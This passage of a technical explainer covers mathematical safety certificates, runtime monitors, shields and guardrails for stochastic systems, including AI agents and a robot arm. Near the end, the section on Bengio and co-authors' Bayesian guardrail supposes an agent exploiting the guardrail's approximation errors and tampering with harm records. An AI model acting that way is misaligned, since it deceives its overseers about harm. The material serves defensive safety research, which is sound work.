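The larger network removed most of the differences between the conditions. With the first condition, the search on the larger network failed after 11 minutes, whereas the successful searches in the table took under 35 seconds. These results depend partly on luck in training, so they don't rank the conditions reliably.

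If a reach-avoid supermartingale $V$ proves a success probability of $p$, then the function $1-(1-p)V$ satisfies a version of the $\lambda$ condition and proves the same $p$. That version can therefore certify a probability at least as high as reach-avoid supermartingales can, provided the search finds the function.

No family of functions was best on every system. On two other polynomial systems, the polynomial searches found certificates and the neural searches didn't. A fourth system contained a sine, so the polynomial method didn't apply, but neural certificates proved a 60% success probability.

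### Using the size of the fluctuations

Ville's inequality, applied directly to a safety margin $h$, uses only its average behaviour and its maximum. *Freedman's inequality* also uses the size of the fluctuations. Suppose $h$ never falls on average, no step takes it more than $\delta$ below its expected value, and the variance of each step is at most $\sigma^2$. With $m=h(x_0)/\delta$ and $s=K\sigma^2/\delta^2$, Cosner and colleagues obtain

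$$\Pr(\text{exit within }K\text{ steps})\ \le\ \left(\frac{s}{m+s}\right)^{m+s}e^{m}.$$

This bound doesn't require $h$ to have a maximum, so it applies when $h$ is the distance from an obstacle. It has been used for a simulated two-legged robot that walks around an obstacle.

When $h$ has a maximum, either inequality can be tighter. Let the maximum be 10, the starting margin 7, $\delta=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$.

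| Steps | Freedman's bound | Ville's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 200 | 8.8% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 30% |

Freedman's bound is much tighter than Ville's over short periods, but it loosens as fluctuations accumulate. In this example, a sufficient condition from Cosner and colleagues guarantees that it is tighter up to 175 steps. With $\sigma=0.5$, it is already worse than Ville's at 100 steps (41%).

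Freedman constructs an exponential function of the margin and the accumulated variance, shows that it is a supermartingale, and stops it at the first crossing. The proof of Ville's inequality uses the same stopping argument, so the improvement for short periods comes from a better function.

The bound can still be very loose. One of the paper's test systems is $x_{t+1}=0.99x_t+d_t$, with random disturbances between $-1$ and $1$. If the disturbances are uniform and $x$ starts at 0, the method gives an upper bound of 20% on the probability of falling below $-20$ within 100 steps. The actual probability is less than one in 10,000. The proof allows the margin above $-20$ to shrink by 1% per step, from 20 to 7.3, although the average margin stays at 20. A worst-case analysis can't rule out falling below $-20$, since 100 disturbances of $-1$ in a row would take $x$ to about $-63$.

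### Unknown parameters

A bound can also be loose because one certificate has to cover many possible models. For example, the certificate $(9/11)^x$ covers the reserve for every gain probability of at least 0.55. From 10 units, it gives a bound of 13% even if the actual gain probability is 0.7.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, let the certificate depend on the unknown parameter. They add the parameter to the state as a component that never changes, so existing certificate conditions apply to the enlarged state. For the reserve with a gain probability of $p$ above 0.5, this allows

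$$B(x,p)=\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^x .$$

From 10 units, the bound is 13% at $p=0.55$, 1.7% at $p=0.6$ and 0.02% at $p=0.7$. Each bound equals the true escape probability, but the certificate assumes that $p$ stays fixed during a run, an assumption that $(9/11)^x$ does not need.

The method can also produce a controller whose actions depend on the parameters. In the paper's main example, the state starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 90%. At each step it changes by

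$$a+u_1+u_2w ,$$

where the controller chooses $a$ between 0 and 0.6, $w$ is random noise between $-0.75$ and $0.25$, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unknown numbers between $-1$ and $1$. If the state falls below 0, it stays there. With $u_1=0$ and $u_2=1$, the largest action raises the state by 0.35 per step on average. With $u_1=-1$, the state falls on average whatever the controller does.

The algorithm divides the possible parameter values into a region where it can prove that the requirement holds and another where it can prove that no controller meets it. Some values may remain undecided, and the user sets the maximum size of that undecided region. According to Mallik and Žikelić, the only earlier method for parametric models with continuous states used finite abstractions and covered only bounded time horizons. Their algorithms require polynomial models, and the two researchers tested a prototype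 on continuous random walks, which are far simpler than a robot or an AI agent.

### When a loose bound is good enough

| Method | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking on a finite model | The exact probability, apart from numerical error | The number of states multiplies with every added component |
| Interval abstraction | An upper and a lower bound | Many cells, and intervals that can make the upper bound vacuous over infinite time |
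| Certificate search | An upper bound for all time | The bound may be loose, or the search may fail |
| Simulation | An estimate with random error | No proof, and every run has to stop |

Simulation and certificates can make up for each other's weaknesses. Someone who simulates the uncapped reserve can stop a run once the reserve reaches 35 units, because the certificate $(2/3)^x$ shows that the remaining risk is below one in a million.

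Whether a loose bound is useful depends on the requirement. If the escape probability must be below 20%, the 10.7% bound that $0.8^x$ gives for a reserve of 10 units is sufficient, and a tighter certificate would not change the decision. If the limit is 5%, a designer using the same certificate would have to reject that reserve, although its true risk is 1.7%. The designer could meet the limit by starting with 14 units, when 8 would be enough. For a limit of one in a million, the designer would need 62 units instead of 35. A safety filter that uses a loose certificate blocks actions that are safe enough.

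Loose bounds are a poor basis for comparing designs. Starting from 10 units, a reserve with a gain probability of 0.56 has an exact escape probability of 9%. A reserve with a gain probability of 0.6 looks worse if judged by its bound of 10.7%, but its exact escape probability is about five times lower than the first reserve's.

When an upper bound exceeds the limit, a lower bound on the escape probability can show whether the system itself is too dangerous. An example from Abate and colleagues is equivalent to a reserve that starts with 10 units and has a 0.51 probability of gaining at each step. Their certificate counts only the runs in which the reserve empties before reaching 50 units, and proves that the probability of running out is at least 62%. Raising the cut-off to 100 units raises this lower bound to 66%, and the true probability is 67%. A designer whose limit is 50% can then stop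 looking for a tighter certificate and change the system.

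## How can one detect during operation that a certificate no longer holds?

All the bounds so far assume that the real system behaves as the world model predicts. If it stops doing so, the guarantee no longer holds, and this can happen without warning. A designer can test the model while the system runs, using the same inequality that bounds the escape probability.

Suppose the designer of the reserve believes that the probability of a gain is at least 0.6 at every step, which makes $(2/3)^x$ a valid certificate. If this belief is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability that the reserve ever runs out. To test the belief, the designer can construct a second nonnegative quantity that doesn't grow on average as long as the belief is true. By Ville's inequality, this quantity is then unlikely ever to become large, so a large value is evidence against the belief.

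### Betting against a hypothesis

The designer starts with one unit of play money and multiplies it by 1.25 after every loss of the reserve and by 5/6 after every gain. If the probability of a gain is 0.6, the average factor is $0.6\times\tfrac56+0.4\times1.25=1$, and if the probability is higher, the average factor is below 1. Under the hypothesis that the probability is at least 0.6, the money is therefore a *test supermartingale*, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The designer can check the money after every step, for as long as the reserve operates, and raise an alarm the first time it reaches 20.

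If the odds are in fact even, then on average the logarithm of the money rises by 0.02 per step and the alarm comes after about 150 steps.

Repeating an ordinary significance test as data arrive raises its false-alarm rate. The usual 5% rate applies to a single look at a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. With normally distributed data, ten evenly spaced looks raise the rate to about 19%, and unlimited looks raise it to 100%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

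The method goes back to Ville's gamblers. Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) gives the example of someone who doubts a weather forecaster. The doubter starts with $1 and each day buys a bet at the price implied by the forecaster's own probabilities, never risking more than the current balance. Turning the $1 into $1,000 after a year or two is convincing evidence against the forecaster. The evidence is just as strong if the forecaster chooses each day what to forecast and the doubter chooses how to bet and when to stop.

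For a single alternative hypothesis, the best bet is a likelihood ratio. Ramdas, Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and their co-authors explain that no other bet makes the logarithm of the money grow faster on average if the alternative is true. The factors 1.25 and 5/6 are likelihood ratios for an alternative in which a loss and a gain each have probability 0.5. Dividing by their probabilities under the hypothesis being tested gives 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for a loss and 0.5/0.6 = 5/6 for a gain.

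A more general measure of evidence is the *e-process*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution the hypothesis allows. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some hypotheses are so broad that no test supermartingale can grow under any alternative. An e-process may still grow, because it can be defined as the smallest fortune among separate bets, one against each distribution in the hypothesis. Ville's inequality applies to e-processes in the same form. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) is a book-length treatment.

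*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) warns that a process with an expected value of at most 1 at each fixed step is not necessarily an e-process. For example, independent draws that are 0 or 2 with equal probability each have an expected value of 1, but someone who stops at the first 2 always ends with 2. The running product of the draws is an e-process, because it stays at zero after the first 0.

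### A monitor for barrier certificates

A certificate trained on samples may be wrong from the start, or it may become wrong when the surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test such certificates during operation. Their hypothesis is the certificate's third condition, that the expected next value of $B$ never exceeds its current value. If $\delta_{t+1}=B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)$ is the latest change in $B$, the monitor updates its evidence $M$ by

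$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,(1+\lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}),\qquad M_0=1,$$

and raises an alarm when $M_t\ge 1/\alpha$. The monitor has to fix the size of the bet, $\lambda_t\ge0$, before it observes the next state. If the hypothesis is true, $\delta_{t+1}$ is at most zero on average, so the average factor is at most 1. $M$ is then a test supermartingale, provided it can't become negative, and the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. The monitor needs only the observed states and the function $B$, not a world model.

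Capping $\lambda_t$ at $1/B(x_t)$ keeps $M$ from becoming negative, because $B$ is never negative and so can fall by at most its current value. At $B=0.2$ the cap is 5. With a bet of $\lambda_t=10$, a fall to zero would multiply $M$ by $-1$, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. A bet exactly at the cap is valid but risky, because if $B$ falls to zero, $M$ does too, and the monitor can never raise an alarm again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

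For the reserve, half the maximum bet gives the factors 1.25 and 5/6 from the play-money example. In general nobody knows the best bet, so Cao and colleagues adapt it to recent changes. They keep a sum $S_t$ of past changes and a sum $Q_t$ of their squares, both of which shrink by 8% per step before the latest term is added, and set

$$\lambda_t=\min\left\{\max\left(\frac{S_t}{Q_t},0\right),\ 100,\ \frac1{B(x_t)}\right\}.$$

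For small bets, $\log(1+\lambda\delta)$ is close to $\lambda\delta-\tfrac12\lambda^2\delta^2$, so $S_t/Q_t$ is roughly the bet that would have done best on the recent changes. If $B$ has been falling, the monitor sets $\lambda=0$, which leaves the accumulated evidence unchanged.

Without the 8% discount, $S_t$ would equal $B(x_t)-B(x_0)$, so if the certificate's value fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and then started to climb, no bet would be placed until it passed 0.5 again.

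### Why not just watch the certificate?

If the certificate is valid, $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$ is a test supermartingale, so the simplest monitor raises an alarm when $B$ reaches $B(x_0)/\alpha$. This is the same as always betting the maximum. The false-alarm guarantee is equally good, but the alarm level depends on the starting state. With $\alpha=0.05$, the level is 0.4 if $B(x_0)=0.02$ and 4 if $B(x_0)=0.2$. If $B$ is at most 1 everywhere, it can never reach 4, so the system can leave the safe set without triggering the alarm.

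For a reserve that starts at 10 units, this monitor raises the alarm when 2 units are left. If the reserve starts at 5 units, $B$ must reach 2.6 to trigger the alarm, but it is only 1 when the reserve is empty, so the monitor gives no warning before the reserve runs out.

Watching $B$ alone works well when $B(x_0)$ is small. If the odds have become even, a 10-unit reserve runs out within 46 steps in about 14% of runs. The half-size bet can't reach 20 that quickly (ten losses in a row, for example, bring it only to 9.3), but watching $B$ alone catches all these runs while 2 units remain.

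Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor in simulation. For each system, they did 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with $\alpha=0.05$. The first two certificates in the table are valid. In the third row, a random push starts at step 100, and the certificate doesn't allow for it. The fourth certificate is a neural network that was wrong from the start, because at one state its value is at most 0.1266 but its expected next value is at least 0.1328.

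| System | Highest alarm rate from any starting state: $B$ alone | Highest alarm rate: adaptive bets | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5%: $B$ alone | Starting states above 5%: adaptive bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator, valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator with a push | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Neural certificate, invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

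Both monitors kept false alarms below 5%. The monitor that watches only $B$ detected the push every time from some starting states, where $B(x_0)$ was as low as 0.001, but missed it from most others. The adaptive monitor detected the invalid certificates from about four in five starting states.

The alarm level can also change during a run of known length $K$. Cao and colleagues set it to $a^{K-t}/\alpha$ at step $t$. With $a$ above 1, the level starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$, which makes early false alarms rarer and detection slower. If $a$ is below 1, the level starts lower and rises to $1/\alpha$, so alarms come earlier but the false-alarm guarantee weakens. In one of their settings, the level starts at 7.4 instead of 20, and the bound on false alarms rises from 5% to 13.6%. Any fixed schedule that is below $1/\alpha$ at some step weakens the guarantee, because some test supermartingale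 stays at 1 until that step and then jumps exactly to the alarm level with probability greater than $\alpha$.

### A robot that stops on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safe in response. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues let the alarm stop a simulated robot arm by locking its joints. The arm's policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The safe set was a box around the workspace.

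The researchers introduced six faults, which rotated the arm's commands or pushed the hand with a constant force. They ran each fault 30 times, for up to 15 seconds per run. Because leaving the box has serious consequences, they used the lower starting alarm level with $\alpha=0.1$, for which the false-alarm bound is about 27%.

| Fault | Left the box without the stop | Left the box with the stop | Runs with an alarm |
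|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 | 25 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 24 |
| All 180 runs | 83 | 19 | 137 |

The stop cut unsafe exits from 83 to 19. A constant alarm level of 10 would have left 40. In one run with a wine bottle, the alarm came 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before the arm would have left the box. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

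Most of the remaining exits were too fast for the monitor to catch. In the drawer task under the stronger push, and in the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds. The monitor needs several surprising changes in $B$ before the evidence is strong enough, so it can't protect against a fault that causes harm sooner.

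The number of completed tasks fell only from 12 to 10, but this understates how many completions stopping can lose, because five of the six faults had already made the tasks impossible. All the lost completions came from runs with the weaker push, where the monitor stopped half the runs even though the arm never left the box. Without a fault, the robot completed 26 of 30 tasks. Stopping doesn't repair the robot after a fault, so the researchers had to change the policy to do that.

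The test also gave the monitor an advantage, because the certificate's input was 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including the positions of all the objects. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors.

The monitor checks whether the certificate still holds, so it can raise an alarm in a run that stays safe. On the oscillator with a push, 47% of runs raised an alarm at the stricter starting level, but none ever left the safe set. Stopping those runs prevented no harm, although the alarms were correct because the certificate was no longer valid.

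### What silence means

A certificate may be wrong even if the monitor raises no alarm, because the evidence may take longer to accumulate. Cao and colleagues found that the invalid neural certificate took about 300 steps to trigger an alarm, so runs of 100 steps raised none. The monitor also checks only the states that the system visits, and a certificate may fail in states that the system hasn't reached yet.

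Small errors take especially long to detect. If the reserve's true probability of a gain is 0.59 instead of 0.6, even the best possible bet needs about 14,400 steps on average to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Starting from 10 units, this error raises the escape probability from 1.7% to 2.6%. But most of that risk falls in the first hundred or so steps, so the alarm usually comes after most of the risk has passed.

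Rare disasters leave no evidence until they happen. Suppose the reserve holds 35 units and the model omits a one-in-a-million chance, at each step, of losing them all at once. The certificate is invalid because $B$ is about $7\times10^{-7}$ and the omitted chance alone adds $10^{-6}$ to its expected next value. The disaster has a 63% chance of happening within a million steps, and until it does, the monitor records only ordinary gains and losses.

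A long run without an alarm can rule out some large errors. If the odds had become even, for example, 1,000 steps without an alarm would be very unlikely. This conclusion requires a stated alternative and a bet that would have made money if that alternative were true, because a bad bet makes no money even against a false hypothesis.

### Error budgets across episodes

Cao and colleagues reset $M$ to 1 at the start of each *episode* (one run of the task), so the false-alarm bound applies to each episode separately. With a bound of $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 99.4%, even if the certificate is valid throughout.

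Shafer describes the same problem in terms of stakes. A scientist who tests 20 chemicals at the 5% level stakes $1 on each, or $20 in total. If the scientist finds one effect, that bet returns $20, so the overall gain is nothing, although the result on its own looks like turning $1 into $20.

To limit the probability of even one false alarm, the designer can divide a total error budget $\alpha$ among the episodes. If the number of episodes is known, each can get an equal share. If it is unlimited, the shares must have a finite sum, for example $\alpha/2^r$ for episode $r$. The risks per step must meet the same condition for a guarantee without a fixed time horizon.

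Smaller shares slow down detection. The following figures assume that the reserve's odds have turned even and that the monitor uses the half-size bet.

| Share of a 5% budget | Alarm level | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in every episode | 20 | about 150 |
| An equal share for each of 100 episodes | 2,000 | about 370 |
| Episode 100, with shares proportional to $1/r^2$ | 330,000 | about 620 |
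| Episode 100, with shares of $\alpha/2^r$ | $2.5\times10^{31}$ | about 3,500 |

Because the evidence grows exponentially, reducing a share to a hundredth of its size makes detection take only about two and a half times as long. Shares that halve each time are a poor choice for long operation.

Never resetting $M$ would keep a single 5% budget for all time, but with a fixed bet the monitor becomes slow to react. While the hypothesis is true, the half-size bet shrinks $M$ by about 2% per step, so after 10,000 normal steps $M$ is about $10^{-87}$. If the odds then become even, $M$ needs almost 10,000 more steps to return to 1.

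*Change detectors* avoid this by allowing false alarms but limiting how often they occur. One method starts a new one-unit bet at every step and adds up the money from all the bets. If nothing has changed, the expected total when the detector stops is at most the expected number of steps, because one unit is staked per step. A detector that raises an alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore runs for at least $1/\alpha$ steps on average before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) proves this guarantee for a general class of such detectors. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm often slows detection.

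At ten steps a second, the alarm level has to be about 315 million for false alarms to be at least a year apart on average. With half-size bets, the detector would then take about 700 steps on average, or 70 seconds, to detect that the reserve's odds had turned even. But the guarantee limits only the yearly rate of false alarms, so the operator should expect more of them in total the longer the system runs.

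### When the true theory is unknown

The monitor tests one certificate, whereas Bengio and co-authors start with a list of theories about how the world works and use Ville's inequality to keep the true one under consideration. Each theory has a *prior* weight, which is its plausibility before any observations. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted it well and lowers the others.

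If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives a bound for this case that holds only after enough data, but doesn't specify how much. An agent's observations aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. The paper therefore uses a different argument for agents, which gives a bound that holds from the first step.

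Let $w_j$ be the current weight of theory $j$ and $p_j(z)$ the probability it gives to the next observation $z$. Write $w_*$ and $p_*$ for the true theory. By Bayes' rule, the next value of $1/w_*$ is $\sum_j w_jp_j(z)$ divided by $w_*p_*(z)$. Its expected value under the true theory is

$$\sum_z p_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(z)}{w_*\,p_*(z)}\ \le\ \frac1{w_*}\sum_j w_j\sum_z p_j(z)=\frac1{w_*}.$$

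So $1/w_*$ is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. Equivalently, a gambler who bets against the true theory by splitting their money among all the theories in proportion to their prior weights is unlikely ever to win much.

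A safety guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose weight is low enough and use the highest probability of harm predicted by the rest as its bound. If the true theory had a prior weight of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, its weight stays at or above 0.05% with probability at least 95%. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9.96% and 0.04%, and predict that an action causes harm with probability 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The guardrail can ignore the third theory and use 2% as its bound. The weighted average of the predictions is 0.3%, but this is not a guaranteed bound, because the second theory may be the true one.

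With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bounds hold for all decisions at once, but each one limits the risk of harm from a single decision. Bengio and co-authors calculate that a guardrail that permits actions with a 10% risk of harm can permit a 93% chance of harm over 25 actions. If the limit for the action at step $t$ is $C_t$, the probability that any permitted action causes harm is at most $\delta$ plus the sum of the $C_t$. For an unlimited run, the limits must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so the guardrail may eventually have to reject every useful action.

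The test of the guardrail used a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally plausible theories about their rewards. Harm occurred when a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. For $\delta=5\%$, the cutoff for ignoring a theory has to be below 0.005%. With very low cutoffs, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most harm but earned little. At high cutoffs, it rejected few actions, harm was frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that caused harm half the time.

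The guarantee needs a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior weight, and the user has to know a lower bound on that weight to choose the cutoff. It also needs exact weights, which are infeasible to compute for most realistic lists. Bengio and co-authors propose approximating them with neural networks but leave open how to correct for the errors, which an agent could learn to exploit.

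Evidence about harm can be unreliable. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail will probably still include both theories when the agent first tries to tamper, so it can block that attempt if tampering is harm under the true theory.

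If the true theory isn't on the list, the weights can be badly misleading. Bengio and co-authors give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin with two theories on the list, one giving heads probability 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. An e-process can expose the error. One bettor bets on a fair coin against the first theory, another does the same against the second, and the smaller of their fortunes typically passes 20 within a few hundred tosses. This alarm shows that both theories are wrong, but it depends on someone having thought to bet on a fair coin.

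## Does the certificate survive when the policy learns or rewrites itself?

A monitor raises its alarm only after the system's behaviour has changed, but a new policy can be checked before a person or a program installs it. This check is necessary because a stochastic barrier certificate $B$ depends on the policy: its third condition averages over the next states that the policy produces. Suppose the manager of the reserve switches from a policy that gains a unit with probability 0.6 to one with even odds. The old certificate, $(2/3)^x$, still gives a bound of 1.7% on the probability of ruin for a reserve of 10 units, but ruin is now certain.

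### Certifying the filter instead of the policy

A safety filter that enforces the third condition makes the certificate independent of the policy. It admits an action $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\mathbb E[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x,\ u_t=u]\ \le\ B(x).$$

The proof of Ville's inequality requires the supermartingale inequality to hold at each step, given everything that has happened so far, but makes no assumption about how the policy chooses among the admitted actions. The escape probability is therefore at most $B(x_0)$ even if the policy chooses at random, uses the whole past, or changes after every step. Mallik and Žikelić call a guarantee that covers every policy *demonic*, although their definition includes only policies that ignore the past.

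For example, suppose the reserve's manager can stake two units at a time instead of one. With $B=(2/3)^x$, a two-unit stake that wins 70% of the time lowers $B$ by 1.4% on average, so the filter admits it. At 60%, the same stake raises $B$ by 17% on average, so the filter blocks it. A learning policy can use the admitted stakes in any combination, and a reserve of 10 units still has at most a 1.7% chance of running out.

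The guarantee needs an admissible action in every safe state and a world model whose probabilities are correct given everything the policy knows. A policy that had learned to predict losses could place its two-unit stakes only when it expected a loss. Each stake would pass the filter, but the reserve would shrink.

### A shield that loosens as it learns

A fixed filter has to allow for the worst case in its world model, which can make it very cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, or *shield*, that permits more actions as measurements come in.

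One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on $\theta$ and an upper bound on $\varphi$, and calculates the stopping distance for the weakest braking these bounds allow. Suppose the strongest braking command is 1 m/s². If $\theta$ is at least 0.8 and $\varphi$ at most 0.2, the train brakes at 0.6 m/s² or more, and from 30 m/s it needs up to 750 m to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 m/s² and the maximum stopping distance falls to 500 m.

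The designer proves before deployment that the set is invariant for all values of the bounds. Tighter bounds may enlarge the set but must not shrink it. Otherwise, a new measurement could put a train outside the set that was inside it a moment earlier.

Because the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this probability from a *safety budget*. With a budget of $10^{-6}$ and an error probability of $10^{-8}$ per refinement, it can refine its bounds 100 times. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run, however long, is safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the guarantee still holds.

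The learning system can choose when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without access to the measured values. It also can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. If it could take ten measurements and keep the most favourable, a bound with a 1% chance of error could be wrong almost 10% of the time.

In simulation, no crashes occurred with either the adaptive shield or a fixed version. The table compares average return (total reward per episode) after training.

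| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovered much of the return lost with the fixed shield. The robot with the fixed shield couldn't learn to cross the river because the shield didn't account for the bridge's position.

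In all tasks except the first, each episode had its own budget of $10^{-7}$. The aircraft trained for 400,000 steps in episodes of at most 40 steps, so there were at least 10,000 episodes, and their budgets add up to at least 0.1%. The simulators also satisfied the shield's assumptions. For a real train, an expert has to write a model that includes the true behaviour and prove that a fallback action, such as full braking, works in that model.

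### How far a policy may move

Without a filter, a certificate can remain valid after small policy changes if its third condition holds with a margin. Suppose that under the certified policy $\pi$, the expected value of $B$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in every safe state where the certificate applies. Let $L_B$ bound how much $B$ changes per unit of distance between states, and let $L_u$ bound how far the next state moves per unit of change in the action.

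If a new policy $\pi'$ chooses actions within a distance $r$ of those of $\pi$, then for the same noise the next state moves by at most $L_u r$ and the next value of $B$ by at most $L_BL_ur$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\ \le\ B(x)-\varepsilon+L_BL_u\,r ,$$

and the certificate remains valid as long as

$$r\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{L_B\,L_u}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.002$, $L_B=0.5$ and $L_u=0.1$, the actions may differ from the certified policy's by up to 0.04, however many updates have been made. Ten updates of 0.04 in the same direction move the actions by 0.4, and $B$ may then rise by 0.018 per step on average. Starting from $B(x_0)=0.1$, the finite-time bound becomes vacuous after 50 steps.

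A small change in a neural network's weights can change its action a lot in some states, so a verifier has to bound $r$ over all the states that the certificate covers. For a policy that chooses among separate options, such as words or commands, the distance between actions may have no useful meaning. If $B$ is at most 1 everywhere, the designer can instead bound the probability that the new policy's choice differs from the certified one. If that probability is at most 0.002, the expected next value of $B$ rises by at most 0.002, which the same slack covers.

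A constant $\varepsilon$, like the margin in the grid check, is possible only for a task that ends. If the system runs indefinitely, the slack has to shrink along with $B$, as it does in the reserve's looser certificate, $0.8^x$. That certificate gives a weaker bound but remains valid for any policy with a gain probability of at least 5/9 (about 0.556). The exact certificate for a gain probability of 0.6 has no slack.

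### Handing over to a new certificate

For a larger change, the designer needs a new certificate. Suppose $B_1$ is valid for the old policy and $B_2$ for the new one, and the change happens at step $s$. Follow the process

$$M_t=\begin{cases}B_1(x_t)&\text{before step } s\\ B_2(x_t)&\text{from step } s \text{ on,}\end{cases}$$

stopped, as before, when the system first leaves the safe set. Before and after the change, $M_t$ doesn't rise on average, because each certificate is valid for the policy in use. If $B_2(x_s)\le B_1(x_s)$, the handover doesn't raise it either. So $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at $B_1(x_0)$ and is at least 1 at any exit. By Ville's inequality, the original bound still covers the whole run, including the time after the change.

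The step $s$ may depend on anything that has happened so far, and the argument works for any number of changes. If $B_2(x_s)$ is lower than $B_1(x_s)$, a later handover may raise the certificate's value by up to the difference, because adding a constant to $M_t$ leaves it a supermartingale.

If the new certificate starts higher than the old one by $\delta$, the bound grows by $\delta$. Suppose a reserve starts with 10 units and a gain probability of 0.6, and the manager then switches to a more profitable policy with a gain probability of 0.55. The new certificate is $(9/11)^x$ for a reserve of $x$ units.

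| Reserve at the change | Old certificate | New certificate | Bound for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 20 units | 0.03% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 35 units | 0.00007% | 0.09% | 1.8% |

Switching to the same new policy causes a loss of 11.7 percentage points if the manager adopts it immediately, but less than 0.1 points if the manager adopts it at 35 units. A system that can choose when to update should therefore do so when it is far from danger.

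The increases add up over many updates. If each update adds 0.001, the bound grows by 0.1 after 100 updates and is vacuous by the thousandth. If the first update may add 0.001 and each later update may add half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 0.002, but the twentieth update may add only about two billionths. Allowances that shrink like $1/k^2$, as in the monitor's error budget, let later updates add more.

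Certifying each new version of the policy separately doesn't limit the total risk, because the risk adds up across versions as it does across renewals of a fixed-period guarantee.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

Finding $B_2$ from scratch may take too long. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses as much of the old certificate as possible when a new obstacle appears. The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first uses a linear program to look for new weights for the last layer of the certificate network. If that fails, it adjusts the policy too, and as a last resort it retrains both networks for the box alone. It checks the result on a grid, with a margin to cover the states between grid points.

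The systems have no noise, so the certificate $B$ only has to stay at or below zero along safe trajectories and be positive at unsafe states. The handover between certificates happens where the system enters or leaves the box, instead of at a set time. At each crossing, the certificate's highest possible value just after must be at most a fixed fraction of its lowest possible value just before. The designer may multiply the new certificate by any positive number to meet this condition, because this doesn't change its sign. A stochastic certificate can't be rescaled this way, because halving its values would also halve the claimed risk.

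| Benchmark | Repair, first obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 1,114 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | failed | 86 s |

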